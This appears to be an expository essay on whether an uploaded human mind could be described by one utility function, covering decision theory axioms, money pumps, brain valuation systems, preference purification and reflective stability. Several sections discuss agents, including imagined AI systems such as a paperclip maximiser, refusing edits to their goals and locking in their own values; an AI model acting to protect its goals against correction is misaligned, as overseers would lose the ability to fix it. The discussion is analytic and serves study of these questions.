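# Can an uploaded human mind be described by a single utility function, and would its motives stay stable under reflection?

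## Uploads, utility functions and reflective stability

Mind uploading, or whole brain emulation, is a hypothetical technology for running a particular person's mind on a computer. Engineers would scan the brain in fine detail, build a software model from the scan and run it on suitable hardware. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) write in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, that the model would behave essentially like the original brain if the procedure worked. Nobody has yet uploaded a human mind.

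Utility functions come from decision theory, the study of how an agent's beliefs, desires and choices should fit together. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that the agent prefers whichever option has the higher expected number. People don't fit this description well. The same person may want to finish a paper, see a friend and go to bed, and which they want most can depend on the hour. A faithful upload of that person would have the same conflicts, but unlike the person, it might also be able to inspect and change its own motives directly.

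### What an upload is, and why it makes a good test case

An upload must reproduce how a person's brain changes state as well as how the person behaves. Sandberg and Bostrom express this as a formal distinction between simulation and emulation. Let x(t) be the state of a brain at time t. A rule f takes that state and the current input I to the next state, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and a rule g turns the state into output, so that O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system *simulates* the brain if it produces the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts from a matching state and receives the same inputs. It *emulates* the brain if its update rule is also f, allowing for a relabelling of the states.

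*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the gap between imitating a person and emulating one with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly. But if asked about a childhood memory that is missing from the diary, it will most likely make one up, whereas an emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that it had none. Similarly, the model could repeat the writer's resolutions to work less without having any of the motives that draw the writer back to work.

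An upload is a working emulation of a particular person's brain, and by assumption it thinks and acts as that person would. This is a large assumption. Zanichelli and colleagues describe models of the worm *C. elegans* that reproduce specific behaviours and whole-brain models of the fruit fly that reproduce known circuit dynamics. Simulations approaching the size of a human brain also exist, but they rest on simplified biophysics, and researchers do not know which biological details a faithful emulation needs. Even an excellent upload would diverge from the original, because neural systems can be chaotic. Sandberg and Bostrom note that three neurons are enough to make a chaotic system. It is therefore reasonable to require only that the upload stay within the range of what the original might have done under the same noise.

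In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) describes the ideal case as a functional isomorph, in which the computer has an element with the same input and output behaviour as each neuron and every other component that matters. He leans towards thinking that such a system would be conscious, but is unsure whether it would be the same person as the original. Neither answer matters here, because an isomorph would make the same choices either way.

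An upload is a better test case than a living person because its whole state sits in computer memory, where someone could inspect, copy and edit it. Copying would help a psychologist who wants to know whether a woman who picks work over company, and company over sleep, would also pick work over sleep. By the third question a living subject is a little more tired and remembers her earlier answers. With an upload, the psychologist could load the same saved state three times and put one question to each copy.

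In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) expects the copies to diverge soon after they start running, which he treats as a practical problem for anyone who wants copies with trustworthy motives. In a passage that the economist Robin Hanson quotes in *Shulman On Superorgs*, he suggests putting copies through exhaustive psychological tests and staged situations while observers watch the emulation software directly. Each copy would work only briefly before a fresh copy of the same saved state replaced it, so that no copy's outlook had time to drift.

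Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* lists changes to the motivational system among the ways a digital mind could improve itself. But inspecting an upload may reveal less about its motives than one would hope. Sandberg and Bostrom's plan depends on the hypothesis that engineers can emulate a brain from low-level data and local update rules without understanding how the whole works. Someone could therefore have a complete and accurate scan without knowing which parts of it are motives.

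### When preferences have a utility function

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out exactly which preferences a utility function can represent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the result in its usual modern form. The options are lotteries, meaning prospects that lead to various outcomes with known probabilities, and a sure outcome counts as a lottery with one prize. The agent's preferences over lotteries must satisfy four axioms:

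- Completeness: of any two options, the agent finds the first at least as good as the second, or the second at least as good as the first. If both hold, the agent is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if Y is at least as good as X, and Z at least as good as Y, then Z is at least as good as X.
- Continuity: if X is the worst of three options, Z the best and Y in between, then some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
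- Independence: if Y is at least as good as X, then a gamble on Y is at least as good as a gamble on X, provided the chances are equal and both gambles pay the same third thing otherwise.

People cross the street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, accepting a minute chance of being run over, so continuity is less absurd than it can look when X is death and Z is a gain of ten dollars. Completeness is harder to defend. One example, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is whether anybody must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty. The answer depends on what a preference is. Some economists identify an agent's preferences with its choices, which makes completeness automatic, since the agent always ends up doing something. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice, and a person may not have formed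 one. An upload that always acts could therefore appear to an observer to have complete preferences while making no comparison between some of its options.

According to the theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u on outcomes such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, which is the sum of u(outcome) × probability over the lottery's outcomes. In the encyclopedia's example, you are choosing a holiday and like Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. You find Bangkok exactly as good as a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok must have utility 3/4.

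Those two starting numbers could have been different. If Amsterdam is set at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok gets 4, and the new function represents the same preferences as the old. In general, if u represents an agent's preferences, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b, so a utility of 4 means nothing by itself. Temperature scales are similar, since Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in the size of a degree and the location of zero.

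The theorem also leaves open how an agent makes its choices. An agent that satisfies the axioms chooses as if it were computing expected utilities, whether or not it actually does.

The classic argument that an agent should satisfy the axioms is the money pump. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes a new professor who prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate post at $5,500, and the associate post to an assistant post at $6,000, but also prefers the assistant post to the full professorship. A dean charges him $20 for each swap, so after three swaps he has his original contract and is $60 poorer. A professor who foresees the whole scheme can refuse the later trades, but Gustafsson constructs other sequences of offers that exploit even him. Gustafsson finds compelling arguments of this kind for completeness, transitivity and independence, but only something close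 to one for continuity.

### Three ways a brain values an option

A person might break the axioms because more than one process in the brain puts a value on each option. The neuroscientist Peter Dayan's version of this idea has been the most influential in discussions of uploads. His 2011 chapter, which *The Human's Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)* (Muehlhauser, 2012) quotes at length, describes three systems.

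The first system, called model-based, plans. It learns a model of which actions lead to which outcomes, searches through possible sequences of actions and picks the one whose outcome is worth most now. This search takes a lot of computation. The second system, called model-free, avoids the search by storing a running value for each action, based on past experience. If an animal has learned to press a lever for cheese and somebody then poisons the cheese, the model-based system predicts a poisoned meal and doesn't choose the lever. The model-free system has stored a high value for pressing the lever but no record of the cheese that produced that value, so an animal relying on it keeps pressing.

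The third system, the Pavlovian one, produces automatic approach to attractive things and withdrawal from unpleasant ones, without planning or using a stored value for the action. Dayan illustrates it with an experiment, reported by Hershberger in 1986, in which food receded when animals walked towards it and would have come closer if they had backed away. The animals could not help approaching. In *Values and actions in aversion*, Dayan and Seymour explain that such responses evolved because they save animals from having to learn what to do, though they make behaviour less flexible.

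Dayan points out that the three systems could share a single utility function for outcomes and still favour different actions, because a stored value can be out of date and a built-in response can be wrong for the situation. So an upload that acts against its own plans may still have only one set of values, which it pursues partly through two flawed methods.

There is good evidence for this division, but its boundaries are less sharp than the labels suggest. *Learning, Reward, and Decision Making* (O'Doherty, Cockburn and Pauli) reviews evidence that planning and habit rely on at least partly distinct neural systems. In *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, Dolan and Dayan (2013) think the two are probably ends of a spectrum. Pavlovian learning may also have model-based and model-free forms, a distinction Dayan and Berridge (2014) drew in *Model-Based and Model-Free Pavlovian Reward Learning*.

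The largest gap, as Muehlhauser conceded, was that nobody knew how the three valuations combine into a choice, or whether the planning system uses a coherent utility function. He was inclined to count the planner's preferences as his real values and disown the rest. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI alignment, was suspicious of this answer because it was so convenient. He imagined someone discovering afterwards that love and friendship had been in the other two systems.

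### Stability under self-modification

An upload with access to its own code could choose its motives as well as its actions. Motives that would survive such a choice are usually called *reflectively stable*. Yudkowsky's *Reflective stability* defines an agent as reflectively stable in some regard if, when it can build a successor or modify its own code, it will only build a successor that thinks similarly in that regard.

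His standard illustration is about Gandhi, who does not want people to be murdered. Gandhi is offered a pill that he knows would make him want to kill. He refuses it because he foresees that he would go on to murder people, which is bad by the values he has now. By the same reasoning, an imaginary machine that cares only about the number of paperclips in the world would turn down an edit that made it care about something else, since fewer paperclips would result.

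A decision rule can be reflectively unstable even if the agents that follow it approve of it. Satisficing is an example. A satisficer accepts any action whose expected utility clears some threshold, so it would be content to build another satisficer. But it might equally well build a maximiser, an agent that always takes the action with the highest expected utility, because the expected utility of building one would also clear the threshold.

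Gandhi's refusal also depends on his knowing what the pill does. According to Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default*, an agent that chooses by consequences and understands how its code affects the world will want to keep its preferences, but actually keeping them takes skill at self-modification or enough caution to leave the code alone. The argument doesn't favour any particular goal. Yudkowsky (2016) observes in *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* that agents with a great many different utility functions would each endorse their own in this way.

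Whether preferences are consistent is a separate question from whether they stay fixed over time. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms constrain an agent's preferences at a single moment. A man could satisfy all four axioms on Monday and again on Tuesday with a different utility function. Conversely, the professor in the dean's office could keep his circular preferences until he retires. Gustafsson accordingly holds the agent's preferences constant throughout each series of trades. Money pumps may therefore give an upload a reason to make its preferences consistent, but whether it would keep them afterward, and whether agents tend to preserve their goals, are separate questions.

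### An upload with three drives

An invented example illustrates the difference between a mind's parts and the mind as a whole. An upload has a free evening and three options: finish a paper (A), see a friend (B) or sleep (C). Each option has a score under each of three drives.

| | A: finish the paper | B: see a friend | C: sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work drive | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Social drive | 0 | 10 | 4 |
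| Rest drive | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Sum | 14 | 16 | 14 |

Each row is a valid utility function. If the work drive alone determined the upload's preferences, for example, the upload would value an evening with the friend the same as a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of finishing the paper and a 40 per cent chance of going to sleep. The table does not show how the drives combine.

Suppose first that the upload adds the scores. It chooses to see the friend, and its preferences over both guaranteed outcomes and lotteries satisfy all four axioms, with the totals 14, 16 and 14 as utilities.

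If the upload chooses between each pair of options by a majority vote of its drives, work and rest carry A over B, work and social carry B over C, and social and rest carry C over A, each by two votes to one. The upload's preferences are therefore intransitive, like the professor's. Starting from A, it would pay a little to switch to C, a little more to switch to B, and more again to get back to A, as long as each fee was too small to change a vote.

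Under a third rule, the upload gives up its current plan only if all three drives agree to the change. They don't all agree on any switch between the options in the table, so the upload carries on with whatever it was already doing. Its preferences are incomplete, which differs from indifference, as a small bonus shows. Suppose the paper comes with a free coffee, and every drive scores the package one point higher than the paper alone, at 11, 1 and 5. An upload that was indifferent between the paper and the friend would now choose the paper with coffee. But if this upload is on its way to see the friend, it keeps going, because the social drive still scores the friend at 10 and the paper with coffee at 1.

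So the same drives with the same scores produce a maximiser, an agent with circular preferences or an agent with gaps in its preferences, depending on the rule that combines them. We could not work out which kind of agent an upload is from a list of everything it cares about, even if the list gave the exact strength of each drive.

The adding rule also assumes that ten points from the work drive count for as much as ten from the rest drive. But utilities have no natural unit. Multiplying the rest drive's scores by 1.5 leaves the preferences they represent unchanged, yet the totals become 16, 16 and 19, and the upload goes to bed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the corresponding problem between people. Two holidaymakers can rank every lottery the same way even though one would be delighted with Cardiff and the other would find it merely the least bad option, so their satisfactions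 can't be added without further assumptions. For drives in one brain, the further assumption would be that the brain converts everything into a common scale, and whether it does is an empirical question.

Whether an uploaded mind has a utility function is thus at least three questions. The first is whether an observer could describe the upload's choices as maximising one fixed function. This is possible under the adding rule, but the voting rule makes it impossible for preferences over these three options. The second is whether the upload contains such a function. Even if it acts exactly as the adding rule predicts, the totals might not appear anywhere in its code. The third is whether an upload that examined its drives and the rule that combines them, and could rewrite both, would arrive at a single utility function and then keep it.

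## The view that an upload already has a utility function

The view that an upload has a utility function from the moment it starts running can mean two things. The weaker claim is that an observer can always write down a function that the upload's behaviour maximises, which is mathematically true of anything that behaves. The stronger claim is about minds and could be false. It holds that the upload has a single set of values but often fails to act on them, much as a chess player who wants to win still blunders.

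### A utility function for any behaviour

Take the upload whose drives vote. It prefers finishing the paper (A) to seeing the friend (B), the friend to sleep (C), and sleep to the paper. No assignment of numbers to A, B and C fits these choices, because it would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A). But an observer is free to give numbers to something other than the three evenings. Let h be the whole history of what the upload has seen and done so far, and let π(h) be the action it takes after that history. Now define

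U(h, a) = 1 if a = π(h), and U(h, a) = 0 otherwise.

The upload gets 1 at every step, and any agent that acts differently at even one step gets less in total, so the upload maximises U. When it pays three fees to go round its cycle and back to A, it gains nothing by way of A, B or C, but it still gets the maximum score because U rewards paying those fees. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the general point that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherent preferences, because the agent might rate that history above every other.

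A milder version of the trick redescribes the options. Finishing the paper when the alternative was a friend could count as a different outcome from finishing it when the alternative was sleep. The three comparisons then involve six outcomes, each appearing only once, and the cycle disappears. Running three copies of the upload from the same saved state would not bring the cycle back, because each copy would still face a different pair of options.

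So a psychologist can't call the upload's preferences circular without assuming that it doesn't care about such differences, or asking whether it does. In *The precision fallacy*, Thoma (2026) treats a change of setting as mere context only if the person judges it irrelevant to the choice. A restaurant's decor, for example, may be part of what a diner is choosing.

The history-based function works just as well for things with no preferences, such as a robot that twitches. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, used this example, among others, in an objection to the idea that a coherent AI must have goals. In a reply to Shah, *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Ronny Fernandez accepts the example and extends it to every object in the universe. A rock, for instance, perfectly maximises the function that gives 1 to whatever the rock actually brings about and 0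 to everything else.

The twitching robot differs from a robot whose goal is to twitch as much as possible, which would have a reason to protect its power supply. The robot that merely twitches will stop when its battery runs out, and under the utility function that fits its behaviour, stopping at exactly that moment has maximum utility.

The function U also doesn't help anyone predict what the upload will do next. If a neighbour offers the upload a trip to the cinema for the first time, an observer must find out what it does before assigning values to the options. Fernandez compares such a theory to explaining an event by saying that the lady down the street is a witch and did it.

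A defender might answer that the function is at least easy to write. Given a working emulation, a few extra lines of code could run it, record its action, score that action 1 and all others 0, and then choose the action with the highest score. The resulting utility maximiser would behave exactly like the upload, but the emulation would make all the predictions, and deleting the extra lines would not change the behaviour.

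### When a utility function is informative

An ordinary utility function is useful because it is much shorter than the behaviour it describes. Listing an agent's choice between every pair of 100 options takes 4,950 entries, but if the choices are transitive, a ranking of the 100 options is enough. If the choices satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, 100 numbers also determine the choice between any two of the infinitely many gambles on those options. The history-based function is no shorter than the behaviour it describes, because it needs an entry for every situation the upload could meet. For ten yes-or-no decisions in a row, that is 1,023 entries.

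Fernandez uses this difference to define goal-directed behaviour. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives the usual definition, that a goal-directed system consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Fernandez proposes that a system seems goal-directed to you when you can best predict it by modelling it as maximising some utility function.

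"Best" could mean least effort. You could predict a chess program's next move by working through its source code on paper, but it is far quicker to ask what you would do in its position if you wanted to win. "Best" could also mean shortest. A program that predicts the twitching robot by repeatedly printing "twitch" is shorter than one that models the world, works out the consequences of every possible twitch and picks the one with the highest utility, and the longer program predicts no better.

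By this standard, whether the upload with three drives has a utility function depends on how it combines their scores. If it adds them, an observer can use the totals 14, 16 and 14 to predict every choice it will make among the three evenings and among gambles on them. If its drives vote, the obvious short description is the table of nine scores together with the voting rule, which includes a utility function for each drive but none for the upload as a whole.

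Shah replied that the definition is too broad. Many people with no technical training predict their laptops best by imagining that the laptop is pursuing some goal, but they needn't worry that it will take over the world. A separate problem for uploads is that, if the best model is whichever works best for a particular observer, an upload could have a utility function for one observer but not another. A stranger might predict it best by treating it as someone who wants to finish a paper, while an old friend would do better with a detailed knowledge of its moods. The length criterion mostly avoids this problem, because switching to another programming language changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed amount.

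So the weaker claim is guaranteed to be true only if "utility function" includes uninformative functions. To find out whether a particular upload has a short utility function that predicts its behavior well, we have to look at how it behaves.

### A single goal beneath the errors

In a 2014 debate on the online forum LessWrong, one participant defended the stronger claim unusually explicitly, proposing a mathematical operator that would take a digitised agent and return its utility function. The input could be an uploaded brain whose internal workings could be inspected, or just a record of behaviour such as chat logs. The operator would not be specific to humans. The hope was to set an AI's goals by pointing it at a person and telling it to maximise that person's utility function.

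The definition relies on a measure I(A, U) of how intelligently an agent A pursues a utility function U. Take a candidate function U and ask how likely the agent is to do better by U than a randomly chosen agent R. The agent's own utility function is the candidate for which this probability is highest:

U(A) = the U that maximises P[ I(A, U) > I(R, U) ].

A strong chess program, for instance, would do better than almost every random player at winning, but would compare far less well at losing quickly or keeping its knights on white squares. Under this definition, its goal is therefore to win, even though some of its moves are bad.

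One objection was that no engineer could turn a huge file of neurons and connections into a utility function, even with a simulator that correctly predicts what the brain will do. The proposer replied that the designers would not have to compute the function first, because the AI needed only a mathematical definition of it and would work from estimates. This answers the objection only if the definition specifies a sensible function.

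A small example shows how the calculation can go wrong. It measures intelligence by the total utility of an agent's picks in the upload's three pairwise choices, and the random agent tosses a fair coin for each choice. Suppose the candidate function gives A a utility of 2, B 1 and C 0. The voting upload picks A over B, B over C and C over A, for a total of 3. The eight equally likely patterns of coin tosses give totals of 5, 4, 4, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 1, so the upload beats the random agent with probability 3/8.

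The other five strict rankings of the three evenings also give 3/8. No function of A, B and C gives more, because the upload's losses relative to the average in some choices cancel its gains in the others. But a trivial function that assigns 1 to the upload's exact pattern of choices and 0 to every other pattern gives 7/8. The definition therefore returns the trivial function if it is a candidate, and a tie between the six rankings if it isn't.

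The proposer had anticipated part of this problem and restricted the candidates to functions of possible universes, in order to exclude functions that simply reward whatever the agent chooses. But a full description of a universe includes what the upload does, so the restriction does not exclude the trivial function. The proposer also allowed that simple functions might need extra weight, and did not claim to have a final formula. The proposer expected the operator to give stable answers for intelligent agents and unstable ones for things that barely count as agents.

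A real upload would provide far more evidence than three choices. It might plan its paper well, find its friend's new address and darken the bedroom before going to sleep. This would show that it is good at pursuing each of the three goals, but not how much of one it would give up for another, which is what the cycle leaves unclear.

Another participant in the debate objected that people have intransitive preferences, and that nothing we know about the brain suggests it contains a hidden, pure utility function that we implement badly. People's preferences also change with how a choice is framed. Some people on holiday would pay to learn whether they had got a job, even though they knew they couldn't act on the news until they returned.

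The proposer easily answered the holiday example by pointing out that uncertainty makes people nervous, and that a utility function can count nervousness as bad. Intransitive choices might be poor choices by an agent whose values are consistent. For example, a chess program might have two ways of choosing a move. One uses quick rules, such as giving check whenever possible, and the other searches ten moves ahead. The two methods will often pick different moves, and some will be bad, but the program's only goal is to win.

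The analogy works because winning at chess is defined independently of how the program plays, so when the program gives a pointless check, we can say which of the two methods was wrong. Nobody has a comparable definition of a good evening for the upload. If its work and rest drives outvote its social drive, and its social and rest drives then outvote its work drive, we can't say which vote was the mistake.

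*The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, an essay that came up in the debate, goes further and questions whether apparent errors always reveal a goal. Its robot looks for anything that appears blue and shoots it with a laser. The essay argues that the robot is not minimising anything and only does what its code specifies. People who watch it are nonetheless tempted to say that it wants to minimise the amount of blue in the world, and that shooting at a blue hologram is a mistake. The proposer thought the example worked only because the robot was stupid, and asked in what sense anyone could give it human-level intelligence if its code stayed the same. Still, an upload might contain a good deal of both goal pursuit and fixed responses. Its search for a friend's address looks like the pursuit of a goal, while reaching for a phone it no longer has looks more like the robot firing its laser.

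The analogy rested on an argument about what intelligence is. The proposer saw no way to define intelligence or practical rationality without a utility function, and concluded that people must approximately have one because they are approximately rational. The proposer also argued that if there is something a person should do, there must be a utility function that determines what she should do. But an agent can be approximately rational relative to many utility functions at once. The upload's choices, for example, fit each of the rankings A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B in two comparisons out of three.

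The critic had suggested elsewhere that an AI could repair intransitive preferences by asking people how they would like to resolve them. The proposer reasonably asked what a person would be reporting in her answer if she had no underlying transitive preferences. One possible answer is that she would be making a decision rather than reporting a preference she already had.

### Keeping the planner and discarding the rest

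The chess analogy applies to people only if some part of the brain contains the goal, as the program's deep search does. In *The Human’s Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)*, Muehlhauser suggested that this part could be the planning system. Any utility function the planning system uses would be hidden because habits and Pavlovian responses also help determine what people do.

If Muehlhauser was right to disown the other two valuation systems, the planner's preferences might be usable in coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an advanced AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought further.

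The animal that keeps pressing the lever for poisoned cheese makes this idea attractive, since few people would side with the habit on reflection. It is harder to dismiss everything the other two systems do. Yudkowsky worried that love and friendship might turn out to be in them, and readers offered several illustrations. One felt that the calculating part of the mind would readily kill a million people to save a million and ten, and that the resistance came from something more like an automatic recoil from evil. The reader admitted that such introspection is weak evidence.

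Another reader worried that a world built to the planner's specifications would not be much fun, because people may get much of their enjoyment from instinctive actions. Muehlhauser replied that on reflection we would want to redesign our minds so that getting what we want gives us pleasure. Someone then asked why we should change what we enjoy to match what we want, and not the other way round. Their example was Kelly, who craves a pickle milkshake that she would find disgusting. A friend could tell her how it tastes. An upload in her position could also delete the craving, or alter its sense of taste so that it liked the drink. It isn't obvious which of these a better planner would choose.

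The proposal also assumes that the planner's goals are its own. A later comment on Muehlhauser's essay suggests that the basic Pavlovian responses are the original source of value, and that the rest of the brain learns what to pursue by predicting them. If so, an upload that deleted its Pavlovian system would keep its current estimates of what is good but lose the responses those estimates predicted.

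Even a clean separation might not produce a single function. Another commenter pointed out that several utility functions can share one method of maximisation. The upload's work, social and rest drives could all operate through planning, each producing a careful plan for the evening. Removing every habit and reflex would then leave the vote and the cycle unchanged.

If engineers could locate the three systems in an upload, they could switch off two of them in a copy and see whether it still called its friends. If it stopped, Yudkowsky's suspicion would have been right. The copy's opinion of the change would settle little, though, because a copy that had lost its affection for its friends might well consider the edit an improvement, and Muehlhauser's proposal depends on what the unedited person would say after reflection.

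### Purified preferences in economics

Economists face a similar problem when they measure how well a policy serves people by those people's own standards. Traditionally they inferred people's preferences from their choices, which works only if the choices are consistent. Many behavioural economists now treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without them. The philosopher Daniel Hausman named this approach preference purification. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that it models a human being as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell.

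Some purifiers have built something close to the 2014 operator. Infante and colleagues describe a method by Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker for a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about risky treatments, but the answers contradict each other. The method first fits prospect theory, a model of choice in which people misjudge probabilities and feel losses more strongly than gains, to the answers. It then removes those two distortions, leaving an expected utility function for the doctor to maximise.

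This procedure gives a definite answer because its first step is to decide which features of the patient's choices are errors. Sometimes this is easy. For example, households on a complicated electricity tariff often pay more than another supplier would have charged for the same electricity. Infante and colleagues accept calling this a mistake because the options can be ranked by price, without relying on anyone's judgement.

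Most of the cases that interest behavioural economists have no such ranking. In an experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who had just been given the same mug wanted $7.12 to part with it. Both groups could go home with the same things. It seems irrational for the mug's value to more than double because a student already owns it, but we can't tell from that whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

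A problem about gambling devised by the economist Maurice Allais has the same structure. In Savage's version, which Infante and colleagues use, many people prefer $500,000 for certain to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Many of the same people prefer a 10 per cent chance of $2,500,000 to an 11 per cent chance of $500,000.

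Let the utility of nothing be 0, that of the smaller prize s, and that of the bigger prize b. The first preference requires s > 0.10b + 0.89s, so 0.11s > 0.10b. The second requires 0.10b > 0.11s, so no utility function of money can satisfy both. Expected utility theory requires a person to give up one of the preferences but does not determine which.

Purifiers usually say that a person's true preference is the one she would have with full information, unlimited powers of reasoning and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues test this with a character called SuperReasoner, who has all these advantages but is otherwise like an ordinary man named Joe. In a cafeteria, Joe is more likely to take the cream cake when it is at the front of the counter. The test is whether the cake's position would also affect SuperReasoner's choice.

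There is no obvious reason why better reasoning should have that effect. Joe has made no logical error and is not missing any facts about cake. He takes what catches his eye, and since he has no settled view about whether to eat cake, there is nothing for extra intelligence to correct. Infante and colleagues hold that blaming choices like his on faulty reasoning is a basic misconception. An upload with a faster processor and a perfect memory would be a fairly literal SuperReasoner, and it might still choose cake based on its position.

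But purification may not need an inner agent. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends the idea behind purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. A purifier who relies on structural rationality can say what a coherent version of Joe's preferences would be without claiming that he already has a flawless reasoner inside him. Thoma also finds it more plausible that purified preferences are the ones a person ought to have, as long as they reflect her actual desires and commitments.

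Thoma's own objection still applies after this change. She grants that people ought to obey the axioms of expected utility theory, partly because of money pumps. But even if the axioms require a person to make her preferences precise, there may be no particular way she ought to do it. Thoma calls it a fallacy to infer from the requirement alone that an economist can already measure the person's interests precisely.

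One of her examples is almost the upload's evening over again. Someone is comparing three flats:

| | Size | Commute | Distance from nature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat C | Small | Medium | Close |
| Flat D | Medium | Short | Far |
| Flat E | Large | Long | Medium |

Between any two flats, she prefers the one with more advantages. D beats C on size and commute, E beats D on size and nature, and C beats E on commute and nature. Each of her desires may be precise, but she has no settled view of how much extra commuting a larger flat is worth. She could become consistent by reversing any one of the three preferences, and her desires need not favour one reversal over the others. On the inner-agent picture, by contrast, at least one of her choices must go against her better judgement. Thoma accepts that this sometimes happens, but says it clearly does not always happen.

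A purifier could settle for a more modest result. Bernheim and Rangel, whose work Thoma and Infante et al. both discuss, first set aside choices made when the person could not attend or think properly. They then rank one option above another only if the remaining choices favor it however the options are presented, and leave the options unranked if those choices conflict. Thoma counts this as one way to avoid the fallacy. Applied to an upload, this method would often produce incomplete preferences, and so would not yield the kind of utility function that the 2014 operator was supposed to return.

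An upload therefore has a real utility function beneath its errors only if something in the upload determines how to correct its inconsistent choices. The fact that the choices ought to be consistent is not enough. Exact exchange rates between the upload's drives would be. If the scores in the table were on a common scale, for example, seeing the friend would have the highest total, and the vote for the paper over the friend would be an error. Without such exchange rates, a complete scan of the voting upload would not show which of its three preferences was mistaken, although the upload could still resolve the inconsistency later by giving one of them up.

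## The view that an upload able to edit itself would acquire a utility function and keep it

Even if a complete scan could not show which of the voting upload's preferences was mistaken, the upload could settle the matter by rewriting itself. Many writers on advanced AI expect a capable agent in that position to do so. They argue that conflict between motives wastes resources, so an agent that can remove it will end up with a single utility function. They add that the agent will then have a reason to protect that function, because the future will go better by its current standard if its later selves keep that standard.

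### The cost of internal conflict

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made the best-known case for this view in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), where he argues that self-improving systems will clarify their goals and represent them as utility functions. In a conference talk on the paper, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he explains that they will do this because an agent with circular preferences wastes time and energy cycling through them, even if nobody has set a trap for it as the dean did for the professor.

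Omohundro argues that markets and natural selection push agents towards consistency only where a competitor is already exploiting a weakness, which would explain why people still have inconsistent preferences despite these losses. A mind that can examine its own structure could look for every possible weakness, and would have an incentive to remove each one if the repair didn't take too many resources. He adds that irrationality in a whole system often comes from a conflict between parts that are each rational. The voting upload is a clear example, because each of its drives is consistent.

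Omohundro's condition about expense limits the argument. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) makes a parallel point about beliefs. An agent whose probabilities are inconsistent can lose money to a clever bookmaker, but one that expects to meet no such bookmaker, or that never bets, loses little by leaving them alone and saves some effort. Similarly, an upload loses something every day to a cycle in its preferences among three ways to spend an evening, but it may never lose anything to a cycle among three careers if it chooses a career only once. We should therefore expect an upload to start by repairing the inconsistencies that cause it significant losses, and it might reasonably stop there.

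### The werewolf

Motives can also conflict when they alternate over time. In a 2022 exchange on LessWrong, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used the example of a werewolf, whose goals change with the moon. Before the full moon, the man has a reason to stop the change, or at least to lock the door. A wolf clever enough to plan would have a reason to stay a wolf. Bensinger claimed that every time-slice of such a mind (the mind at one moment) wants stability, and that the slices disagree only about whose goal to stabilise.

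An ordinary upload's priorities would change over the day, with work mattering most at nine in the morning and sleep at eleven at night. If it could edit itself at any time, the version of it that acted first could make its own priorities permanent. The upload might pass through many unstable sets of priorities, but it would eventually leave each of them and stay in the first stable one it reached.

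The comparison works better for some motives than for others. An exhausted person wants to sleep now, but has no wish to put sleep first next week. Someone who wants to finish a paper, or who cares about a friend, has aims that extend into next week. So the slices that would want to make the upload's goals permanent are mostly those in which a motive with lasting aims is strongest.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist replied that unchecked optimisers tend to go wrong, and that few people would turn themselves into one. A woman who badly wants to finish a paper, for example, can see that her friendships would suffer if that goal governed everything she did. If most people would refuse the edit after thinking about it, Bensinger is wrong about where reflection leads.

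A possible answer is that people would refuse because the goal on offer is too narrow. Someone who declines in order to protect her friendships and her freedom to change her mind shows that she values those things too, and a utility function could include them. Her fixed goal could even be to do whatever she would conclude was best after long reflection, and she could keep it forever while her opinions about what it required changed. But nobody has worked out what this goal would require of an upload. If two equally careful courses of reflection would end in different conclusions, the goal does not determine a single utility function.

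### A bargain over the evening

If no slice can be sure of acting first, agreement may be safer than a race. We can calculate what the upload with three drives would gain from one. Suppose it goes round its cycle so often that it spends a third of its evenings on the paper (A), a third with the friend (B) and a third asleep (C). The average scores are then

- work drive: (10 + 6 + 0)/3 = 5.33
- social drive: (0 + 10 + 4)/3 = 4.67
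- rest drive: (4 + 0 + 10)/3 = 4.67

less whatever the upload pays to keep switching. Now suppose it edits itself to roll a die at the start of each evening, with a one-third chance of each option, and to stick with the result. The averages are the same as before, but the switching costs have gone, so all three drives do better.

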